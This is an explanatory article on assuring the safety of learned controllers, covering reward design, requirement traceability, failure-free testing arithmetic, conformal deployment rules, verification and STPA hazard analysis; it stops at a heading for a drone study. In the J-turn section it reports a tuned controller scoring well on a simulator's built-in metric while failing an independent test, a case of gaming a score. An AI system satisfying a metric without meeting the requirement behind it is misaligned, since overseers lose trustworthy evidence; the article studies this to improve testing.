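# Specification and reward design in the safety assurance of learned controllers

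## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to assure one?

A learned controller is a rule for controlling a machine or an operation that engineers obtain by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself until it scores well. An engineer designing a conventional controller derives the control law from a model of the machine and writes it down. Reinforcement learning is attractive when engineers can score the outcome but do not know how to write the law, and researchers have used it for autonomous driving, robots, energy management and aircraft manoeuvres. Assuring a learned controller means giving people who did not build it good grounds to believe that it is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers and regulators have long done this for hand-written software. It is less clear how far their experience applies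 to learned controllers, and in particular whether the grounds should come from the requirements, reward and training that produced the controller or from tests of the finished controller.

### A small example

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) work through the development of a simulated delivery vehicle with separately driven left and right wheels. The vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out. Hitting an obstacle on the way would badly damage it, and lingering in any of eight unsafe zones may harm the goods. All the positions change at random between missions.

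At each discrete time step, the controller receives a description of the situation, called the state *s*. Here the state consists of 48 numbers, with sixteen range readings each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle. Strictly, a state should contain everything that affects what happens next, but these readings omit some of it, such as how much energy remains. The controller then outputs an action *a*, which here is a speed between −1 and 1 for each wheel. The transition is the rule, usually probabilistic, that determines the next state from the current state and action. During training, a simulator computes the next state in place of the real world.

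After each step comes the reward, a single number. In tidied notation, the vehicle's reward at step *t* is

R_t = β(D_{t−1} − D_t) − c_t

where D_t is the distance to the goal, β is a constant that scales the progress term, and c_t is a penalty: 0.1 if the vehicle is in an unsafe zone, 10 if it hits the obstacle, and otherwise nothing. A policy, written π, maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. Theorists call the whole arrangement of states, actions, transitions and rewards a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history.

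The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E_π[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + … ]

E is the average over everything random that can happen while the policy is in control. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 10 counts in full on the next step but for only about 3.7 a hundred steps later. Because the formula is an average, a rare disaster can count no more than a common minor problem. Leaving discounting aside, a one-in-a-hundred chance of this vehicle hitting the obstacle lowers the average by 0.1, exactly as much as one step in an unsafe zone.

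Imrie and colleagues train the vehicle with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, which uses two neural networks. The critic estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state. The actor sets the wheel speeds, and the algorithm adjusts its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to favour actions with higher estimated returns. The developers planned an initial 500 episodes, each ending at the goal, at a collision or after 500 steps. Once training stops, the vehicle needs only the actor to drive, not the critic or the reward formula.

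### Hazards, requirements and assurance

Safety engineering starts from hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm, and from risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. For the delivery vehicle, a structured hazard review found that a total of about 20 steps in unsafe zones during a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. A damaged vehicle was a different kind of hazard, because someone has to retrieve it. The developers used this analysis to write three requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal with energy to spare in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most one mission in ten.

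Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, for instance by counting collisions over many simulated missions. Validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. Deciding whether one collision in ten missions is tolerable in a building where people walk around is part of validation, because counting collisions cannot show what rate is acceptable.

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic condition would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, and must be so improbable that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type.

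Probabilities of this sort suit parts that break, such as a valve that sticks once in so many flight hours, better than they suit mistakes, such as a wrong formula that is wrong on every flight. The FAA distinguishes between failures and errors. A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer functions as intended. An error can be a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Development assurance addresses errors through planned and systematic work to establish, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected them. A component's development assurance level determines how much of that work it needs. For airborne software, the levels run from E, where a malfunction would have no safety effect, to A, where it could be catastrophic. Manufacturers determine the level using two industry guides, ARP4754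 and ARP4761, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes.

The distinction matters for learned controllers because they can cause harm even when every part works. If the delivery vehicle cuts through unsafe zones because the penalty for doing so was too small, somebody made a design error, but no part has failed.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines an assurance case, also called a safety case, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The setting is part of the claim because, as the paper points out, physically identical humanoid robots may present different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory.

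### From an aircraft requirement to a line of code

Developers of conventional airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C. The standard centers on the trace, a recorded link between a requirement and whatever implements it. Suppose an airliner has ground spoilers, panels on the wing that rise after touchdown to reduce lift. The details below are invented, but the levels are the usual ones.

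| Level | What engineers write |
|---|---|
| Aircraft requirement | The ground spoilers shall not deploy in flight. |
| System requirement | The spoilers shall deploy only when both main landing gears carry weight. |
| High-level software requirement | The software shall send the deploy command only while the left and right weight signals are both true. |
| Low-level software requirement | The checking function shall return "true" only if both signals have been true for three consecutive samples. |
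| Source code | A few lines that count samples and compare two signals, under a comment with the requirement's number. |
| Test | Supply one true and one false signal, then two true samples and a false one, then three true samples, and compare the results with the requirement. |

According to *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), a trace from code is typically just that comment, which an engineer adds by hand. The comment proves nothing on its own, but writing it forces the engineer to think about why each piece of code exists. An engineer who cannot find a requirement for a function may discover that the function is unnecessary or, worse, that it adds behaviour nobody wanted. A requirement with no code traced to it suggests that somebody forgot to implement it. Developers also measure which parts of the code their requirements-based tests exercised. One purpose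 of this measurement is to help demonstrate the absence of unintended functions, according to the standard's companion guidance, as quoted in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020).

DO-178C does not fix the order of the work, but the finished documents and code must agree. Developers may write code, return to the requirements, and even add all the traces at the end, although Aravantinos and Diehl advise against it.

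### Where the trace breaks

One system requirement is that the delivery vehicle hit the obstacle in at most one mission in ten. Because the network has complete control of the vehicle, Imrie and colleagues give this requirement to the learning engineers unchanged. The next level down is the trained network, which consists of layers of multiplication and addition with weights set by the learning algorithm. No weight or line of the surrounding code corresponds to the collision limit.

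Better documentation would not close this gap. Under DO-178C, a low-level requirement is one from which a programmer can write code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could break a task down that far, they could program it by hand, and that they use neural networks where no such breakdown has succeeded. Aravantinos and Diehl replace the missing levels of requirements with whatever the training software needs to produce the network: the training data, the network's architecture, and a learning configuration that includes the formula for measuring error. Their paper covers only networks that learn from labelled examples. For a learned controller, the nearest equivalents are the training environment, which generates data as the vehicle drives in it, and the reward function.

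An anonymous reviewer for SAFECOMP 2019, a safety conference that rejected the paper, objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. The objection is fair, and it applies at least as strongly to rewards. The delivery vehicle's reward includes a penalty of 10 for a collision and 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone, but it does not include the limits of collisions in one mission in ten and 20 unsafe steps. The twenty-first unsafe step therefore receives the same penalty as the first. The network could not treat those two steps differently anyway, since it has no memory and no input that counts them. The developers chose penalties that discouraged collisions and time in unsafe zones, trained the vehicle, and then found that it hit the obstacle in 7.56 per cent of 1,000 test missions.

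The policy also depends on the simulator. In this example the developers stipulate that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which a real project could not do. If the simulated wheels gripped better than the real ones, the same requirement and reward would produce a policy fitted to the simulated vehicle rather than the real one.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) partly blames non-determinism, arguing that a neural network does not reliably return the same output for the same input. That describes this vehicle poorly, because once training has stopped, its actor network always gives the same wheel speeds for the same readings. The paper is more convincing when it observes that the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights.

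A reviewer also cannot make up for the missing trace by judging the network's outputs one at a time, because whether a pair of wheel speeds is safe depends on where the vehicle goes next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) therefore treats safety as a property of the controller and its environment together, over time. Code coverage doesn't help much either. A network runs through much the same arithmetic on every input, so one test can exercise nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour on other inputs. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that developers cannot use traces to show that they have implemented every requirement, and cannot rule out that training introduced unintended behaviour.

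### Three claims and two rivals

Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop, in the report *Science of Safe AI* (2025), called for safety to become a first-class objective in the design of learning algorithms. Put that broadly, the demand runs together three claims that a person could accept or reject separately:

- Assurance needs early requirements. Developers should identify the hazards and write the requirements before they train anything.
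- Assurance needs evidence about the reward: the formula itself, and some reason to think that a policy which scores well on it will also meet the requirements.
- Assurance needs evidence about training, such as the simulator, the algorithm, the range of situations the controller met, and the versions that developers tried and discarded.

A regulator could insist on early requirements and then test the policy against them without reading the reward function. A developer could write an excellent reward but train the policy on a poor simulator. Another team could document the reward and training in detail but not write down the requirements until the end. The reward has no settled place even in the two works above from the University of York. McDermid and colleagues mention it under the requirements for the learned component, whereas Imrie and colleagues fix the requirements in the first two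 of six stages and design the reward in the fourth, alongside the model.

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) sorts assurance methods by the stage of a system's life they serve: development, test and evaluation, or operation. All three claims concern development, while competing claims put more emphasis on the later stages.

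A rival approach is to judge the finished policy by what it does, in simulation, on a test track or through mathematical analysis of the network. How much such tests can establish is a separate question. Supporters of this approach see the reward as only a training tool. It is absent from the delivered vehicle, and a bad reward that happened to produce a safe policy would have done no harm.

The other rival approach is to enforce safety at run time. Collins Aerospace assumes that developers cannot fully assure a learned component, so it builds a protective architecture around it. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) is a recent example, so far only in simulation. A learned policy supplies part of the command to the aircraft, a conventional feedback controller corrects it, and a filter limits how far and how fast the control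 surfaces can move. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) instead limits a hovering drone's policy to feedback laws that the designers have certified in advance to keep the drone within a safe set of states. If the certification is sound, even a badly trained policy cannot choose an unsafe law.

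## How much can testing the finished controller show?

There is a good argument for judging a learned controller by its behaviour alone. Only the trained policy goes into service, and a tester can run it without relying on the developer's claims. Careful development also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Training involves random starting weights and random exploration, so two runs with the same reward and simulator can produce policies of quite different quality.

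Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, argue that validation must be independent of training. They tested G-Maneuver, a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. Language-model agents had tuned the controller over repeated simulated attempts. The agents worked to a score that penalised heading error, collisions and jerky motion, much like a reward, although this was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The reported success rate was 90.11 per cent on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials in which they varied the weather, the start and the timing of the manoeuvre. They also required the car to have stopped spinning and sliding before the controller handed back control. Only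 195 trials, or 16.9 per cent, passed.

The drop exaggerates the controller's weakness. Many of the trials changed two switching thresholds in the controller itself, and six of the twelve threshold combinations never passed. Trials that began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road never passed either, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Without those early starts, the best combination passed 75 per cent of its trials.

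Another of their results is harder to dismiss. The simulator's built-in score measured the heading change over the whole run and allowed an error of 25 degrees. By that score, one combination of thresholds was the best, with 54.2 per cent success. The same combination never passed the independent test, because the car typically stopped turning at about 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way after the controller had disengaged.

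### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

A few tests can expose a bad controller. It takes far more to show that a good controller is good enough.

Suppose a policy fails each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only one time in twenty:

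(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A policy that passes 1,000 trials without a failure probably fails fewer than three times in a thousand. Similarly, T failure-free hours of continuous operation give an upper limit of about 3/T failures per hour.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied an equivalent formula to self-driving cars. Its benchmarks were the rates of death and reported injury on American roads in 2013. The table lists those benchmarks alongside a modest target and an aviation target.

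| Claim to support with 95 per cent confidence | Testing needed if nothing fails |
|---|---|
| At most one failure in ten missions | 29 missions |
| At most 77 injuries per 100 million miles | about 3.9 million miles |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and that distance is enough only if there are no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to measure a death rate of about the human level to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

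The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had already made the same point about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They set a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Seeing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

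Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why such a strict target is reasonable. Even at a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Less dangerous systems need much less testing. The delivery vehicle's 1,000 test missions were plenty for checking a limit of one collision in ten missions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a meaningful number on software reliability in at least some cases, and that in those cases engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

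### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n rule holds only if the test cases are, as Littlewood and Strigini put it, statistically representative of the inputs the system will meet in operation. A million failure-free hours in dry weather, for example, provide very little evidence of how a controller will behave in snow.

The policy must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired version seems to be another long run without failure. Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, so there is even less reason to carry over the hours an earlier version accumulated.

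A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion hours in about four months, but the result would be an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator. To apply that limit to a real aircraft, engineers would need to know that the simulator omits nothing that causes a failure as often as once in a billion hours, and they cannot learn that from more simulation.

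In the J-turn study, Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared their simulated car with a real Mini Cooper that made two J-turns. The real car turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. But the simulator produced sideways accelerations of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can generate on asphalt, while the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much as the real one. Harder cornering should make a car roll more, so the simulated suspension was probably too stiff. The researchers could therefore trust the simulator to predict how far the car turned, but not how close it came to rolling over.

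### Getting more out of each test

Most random tests run the controller in easy conditions. If engineers have some idea of where the controller is likely to fail, they can concentrate their tests on difficult conditions.

Rare-event methods do this and then correct for the bias. Suppose storms occur in one operating hour in 1,000, and the tester makes half of all test hours stormy. Storms are then 500 times as common in testing as in operation, so each failure in a storm counts as only 1/500 of a failure in the estimate. In general, a tester who draws conditions x with probability q(x), when they occur in operation with probability p(x), multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x) before averaging. This can greatly reduce the testing needed. Chandra Shekar and colleagues cite work in which specially trained adversarial vehicles reduced it by orders of magnitude. The tester still has to know how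 common storms are, and an error in that figure causes an error in the estimate.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for a controller's failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes this search as a Markov decision process in which a second learning agent looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. For an aircraft, that might be a particular series of gusts. *ROBOGATE* itself tests robot policies under fixed settings instead of sequences of events. It concentrates its samples near the boundary between success and failure and applies pass marks derived from industrial safety standards.

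*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) covers agents that rarely fail. Its method, Priority Random Testing, starts with the values the tester expects to be hardest and spreads the remaining tests evenly. The method builds on adaptive random testing, an older technique which assumes that failures cluster, so that a pass at one point makes failure nearby less likely.

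Clustering is a reasonable assumption, but it can be wrong. Chandra Shekar and colleagues started their search at the extremes of each range and worked inwards. With 631 of the 1,152 trials, the search found 181 of the 195 conditions in which the controller passed. It missed two small groups of passing conditions surrounded by failures. Missing safe conditions does little harm, but a search of this kind could just as easily miss a small group of failures in a controller that otherwise works.

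### From failure search to a decision

An operator with a list of failures still has to decide whether to switch the controller on. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical rule for that decision in continuous industrial processes. They tested it on simulations of a papermaking line and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark for chemical plant control.

The operator begins with what Jang and colleagues call a deployment contract. It specifies the expected mix of conditions, here 70 per cent normal and 30 per cent stressed, for example by sensor noise, delays or drift. It also sets the highest acceptable failure probability at 5 per cent and the tolerated chance of approving an unsafe policy at 10 per cent, and specifies a conventional controller to fall back on. Each simulated run receives a score that falls with safety violations, poor worst-case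 performance and slow recovery. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

The next step is boundary search. A statistical model predicts the score μ(x) under untested conditions x, along with its own uncertainty σ(x). The program then tests the conditions for which this quantity is largest:

a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

The first term favours conditions close to the pass mark, the second favours conditions where the model's predictions are uncertain, and w(x) is larger for conditions that are common under the contract. The constants β and γ set the balance. The search needed an average of 152 simulated runs, compared with 185 to 320 for three other methods.

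A small neural network reads a summary of the search and predicts the policy's failure probability, p̂. Because that prediction may be too optimistic, Jang and colleagues check the network on about 500 other policies whose failure rates they have measured in fresh scenarios. The prediction error counts as zero for a safe policy and as 1 − p̂ for an unsafe one. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the value about nine-tenths of the way up as a safety margin, q. The decision rule is then:

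- Deploy if p̂ + q is at most 0.05.
- Do not deploy if p̂ is above 0.05.
- Otherwise abstain, and use the conventional controller.

If the new policy is like the 500 others, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding q. The rule can deploy an unsafe policy only if that policy's error exceeds q, so the probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10 per cent. Statisticians call this approach conformal risk control.

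In the simulations, 4.4 per cent of the policies the rule deployed were unsafe, against 8.6 per cent for the best competing method. The rule reached a definite decision for 88.6 per cent of policies. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4 per cent. It also rose when real conditions departed from the contract, to 7.2 per cent with a 10 per cent mismatch and 19.4 per cent with a 30 per cent mismatch. Regular recalibration reduced the unsafe share at 30 per cent mismatch to 9.2 per cent.

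The guarantee is weaker than these results. It limits unsafe deployments as a share of all candidate policies, so if the rule deployed only one candidate in five, half of the deployed policies could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. It also rests on four assumptions. The candidate and the 500 other policies must be statistically interchangeable, the data for search and calibration must be separate, the predicting network must stay fixed, and the failure limit must be below 50 per cent. The last is trivial to meet, and the middle two can be met by following the procedure carefully.

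Because of the first assumption, the method's guarantee depends on a truthful account of how the developer trained and selected the policy, even though the method works after training and treats the policy as a black box. Jang and colleagues produced their pool by training with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. A developer who trained fifty policies and submitted only the best would break the assumption, and nobody could detect this by testing the submitted policy.

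At a limit of 5 per cent, it is also hard to improve on a simpler test. If a policy passes all 59 runs drawn at random from the contract, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time, without training any other policies. A policy with occasional failures would need more runs, but the pool of 500 makes most sense for an operator who has many similar policies to approve. Jang and colleagues say their method should not replace certification in aviation or medicine.

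### Certification without access to training

Some certifiers are nevertheless interested in evidence that does not depend on the developer's records. In October 2026 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, and the software company QuantPi announced a partnership to test AI systems for regulated products, beginning with robots and other industrial machines. QuantPi's software measures how an AI system behaves and attaches confidence limits to the results, without access to the system's internal parameters or training data. The companies intend TÜV SÜD to use the results as evidence when it assesses whether a product complies with the law.

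QuantPi's chief executive describes the arrangement as "formal recognition" of the company's evidence by a certification body, while TÜV SÜD's head of machine safety describes it as a path towards future certification. Their announcement names no machine certified in this way and gives no failure rate or number of tests. It shows that a certifier is willing to use black-box statistics, but shows little about what those statistics can support.

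Testing without the training records is attractive because a manufacturer that buys a controller may never receive them, and the supplier may have good commercial reasons to withhold them. But the 3/n limit still applies to QuantPi's tests, and a tester without the records has a harder time deciding what to test. Chandra Shekar and colleagues could make their tests of G-Maneuver independent of its training because they knew how it had been trained. They varied the road surface and starting condition because the developers had used only one of each, and they checked whether the car was still sliding because the training score ignored it.

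TÜV SÜD does not rely on final tests alone. In the same month, TÜV SÜD and Accenture (2026) presented a concept for assessing factory robots in simulation before a company installs them. Germany's TÜV organisations also plan a joint certification programme for 2027. According to mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, one certificate will involve document checks and site visits, and another will add tests of selected properties, such as how a system copes with unexpected inputs.

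### What a proof adds

Formal verification is not subject to the 3/n limit because it covers every input in a region at once. Suppose a robot's speed command must stay below 0.5 whenever its front sensor reads less than one metre. A verification tool tries to prove that no such reading breaks the rule, whereas a tester could try a million of them and still miss one that does.

One common technique is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If two inputs x and y each lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − y) must output a value between 0 and 2. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives guaranteed limits on the network's output, but these limits are often too wide. If two units both carry the value x and a third subtracts one from the other, the answer is always zero, but a tool that treats the two units as independent will report a range from −1 to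 1. The tool can tighten the range by dividing the inputs into smaller regions, though the number of regions may grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

Researchers have verified small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but *Science of Safe AI* lists serious problems of scale as a general limit of verification. It adds that verification often cannot handle properties that have no mathematical form. A person can easily understand "Do not drive at a pedestrian", but nobody has a formula that identifies every camera image containing a pedestrian.

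A safety proof also needs a model of the world outside the network. Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that the description may not match reality. To prove that the robot never hits a wall, engineers need a model of its brakes as well as its network. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the robot can hit a wall even though the proof contains no errors.

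### A test needs a requirement

Every method described so far requires someone to define failure. Butler and Finelli note that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit to be useful, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For G-Maneuver, the same setting was the best available under one definition of success and completely useless under another.

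Testing the finished controller therefore cannot replace written requirements. A developer could train the policy first and write the requirements the day before the test, but would then be tempted to write ones that the policy already meets.

The reward is different, because a tester can count collisions without seeing it. Knowing the formula may suggest what to test, as it did for the J-turn, but it does not change whether a trial counts as a pass or a failure. If the acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure and the test conditions match real use, a regulator could reasonably approve a controller whose reward nobody had documented. But when a controller's failure could kill people, no feasible number of tests is enough.

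### Process evidence and its critics

Engineers of conventional software faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli saw two options, both unappealing. Engineers could accept less demanding targets or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment. Standards for the most critical software largely follow the second option and instead require development assurance, which is evidence that the software was developed carefully.

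*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. The general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but notes that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

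The obvious objection is that careful work does not measure safety. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, required an extremely expensive form of test coverage before studies had substantiated its benefits. Littlewood and Strigini quantified the objection. Suppose a development method has produced n systems, all of which met their reliability target, and there is no other reason to trust the method. The probability that the next system will also meet its target is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody could tell that the earlier systems had met such demanding targets. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini later called for more rigour in the use of process evidence.

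The objection succeeds against anyone who treats compliance with a standard as proof of one failure in a billion hours. It does not rescue testing, however, because the same paper by Littlewood and Strigini shows how much a test result depends on prior belief. For an observer with no prior information, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability

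t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the controller will last another 1,000. Another observer may already have had strong reasons to expect about a million hours before the first failure. In the simplest version of the model, the same test raises that observer's expectation from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000 hours, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from those earlier reasons.

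*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a related criticism of Kalra and Paddock. The post argues that it is unrealistic to treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its accident-free miles, since nobody would develop one without many precautions. The better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people could justify beforehand.

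For conventional software, part of that earlier confidence comes from simple designs, small changes to trusted products, and a trace from each requirement to the code. A large neural network trained from scratch offers little of this. If a developer wants to claim much more than the tests can show, the remaining support has to come from proofs, safeguards around the policy, or the policy's requirements, reward and training. A new training method also has no record of success, so n is zero and the formula above gives a probability of one half.

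There is little official guidance on what such development evidence should contain for reinforcement learning. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), prepared for NASA, lists evidence ranging from requirements and data through training to the installed network. It covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

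## How are safety requirements written for a learned controller?

Engineers usually derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. The resulting requirements are in ordinary language, such as "the drone must keep its distance from trees". Engineers then have to add the distances, deadlines and operating conditions that a tester or a verification tool needs. Imrie and colleagues treat this translation as a separate stage of development.

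A long-established way to start is with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries. A team divides the design into small sections and considers what would happen if something in each section departed from its intended value. Prompts such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" help the team think of departures. For the wheel speeds of a delivery vehicle, "reverse" might lead the team to consider the vehicle backing into someone.

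HAZOP looks for departures from the intended design, so it can miss hazards in that design. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that analysts cannot assume that the specified functions are safe. One of their examples is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs was expected to produce a false touchdown signal, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The signal caused the software to shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no component had failed.

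### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. It treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because something in the system gave a harmful command, withheld a necessary one, or gave a correct command that had no effect.

The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. "Aircraft comes too close to another aircraft" is a hazard. Strong wind is not a hazard in this sense, because the designers cannot control it, and neither is "aircraft in flight", because an aircraft has to fly. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, so the first constraint here is that the aircraft must keep a minimum separation.

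Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process. Commands run downwards, for example from pilots to a brake computer to the brakes, and feedback runs upwards. Each controller has a process model, which represents the current state of the process, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to choose commands. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses this loop to explain the lander's crash. Leg vibration produced false feedback, which put "on the ground" into the process model, and the algorithm chose a command that would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground.

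The analysts then look for contexts in which each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen, shown here for an aircraft's automatic brake. Reversing each unsafe command produces a requirement.

| Problem with the command | Unsafe command | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not brake during the landing roll. | It must brake during the landing roll when armed. |
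| Harmful | It brakes during a normal take-off. | It must not brake during a normal take-off. |
| Badly timed | It brakes too late after touchdown. | It must brake within a set number of seconds of touchdown. |
| Wrong duration | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. | It must not stop braking before taxi speed. |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories a provably complete list of the ways a known command can go wrong. Analysts may still miss a relevant context, such as a take-off that the pilots abandon halfway down the runway.

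Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might not work. In one scenario, the anti-skid function briefly releases and reapplies the brakes, and the wheel-speed signal may touch zero during this. A controller that treats the zero as a sign that the aircraft has stopped will not brake. In another, the controller brakes correctly, but the wheels slide over a wet runway. Such scenarios lead to further requirements, for instance that the controller must not treat a momentary zero as a stop. Every entry in the analysis references the hazard it came from, so a reviewer can trace a requirement back to the loss it is meant to prevent.

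Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at lower cost. However, they are the method's leading advocates, and they cite MIT's own STPA workshops as the source for the comparisons.

### STPA for a controller nobody wrote

A neural network has no separate process model or control algorithm for an analyst to inspect. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL-STPA* that ordinary STPA therefore does not work for reinforcement learning, because analysts would have to examine every combination of state and action at once.

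Most of a Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can be done without knowing how a learned controller chooses its commands, because the control structure shows only which commands it can give. Leveson and Thomas apply the same steps to human pilots, whose reasoning analysts can't inspect directly either. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) used STPA on an autopilot that had learned formation flying by reinforcement learning. They derived unsafe control actions, scenarios and safety requirements from the interactions between a ground station, a piloted lead aircraft and an unmanned wingman. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts applied STPA to a research-stage insulin controller. They met every two weeks from February to August 2023 and worked on two analyses in that time.

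A learned controller differs from a conventional one mainly in how engineers find its loss scenarios. An engineer can read the code of a conventional brake controller and see that it treats zero wheel speed as a stop, but has to find such a weakness in a neural network by experiment.

RL-STPA organises those experiments. The team defines losses and hazards as usual, trains a policy on the whole task, and then divides the mission into phases it can test separately. Within each phase, the team varies the conditions over a grid. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest adding noise to the sensors, blocking up to half the field of view, delaying observations by up to five frames, slowing the actuators and raising the wind to 40 miles per hour. The team uses the failures it finds to restrict where the policy may operate, or to change the reward and the curriculum (the sequence of training conditions).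 It then tests the retrained policy.

Testing every combination of disturbances soon requires too many simulated flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues list eight kinds of disturbance, and five levels of each would make 390,625 combinations. At 20 flights per combination, a single phase would require almost eight million flights. They propose sampling the more important conditions more heavily, but acknowledge that even systematic testing may miss rare failures.

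### The drone study

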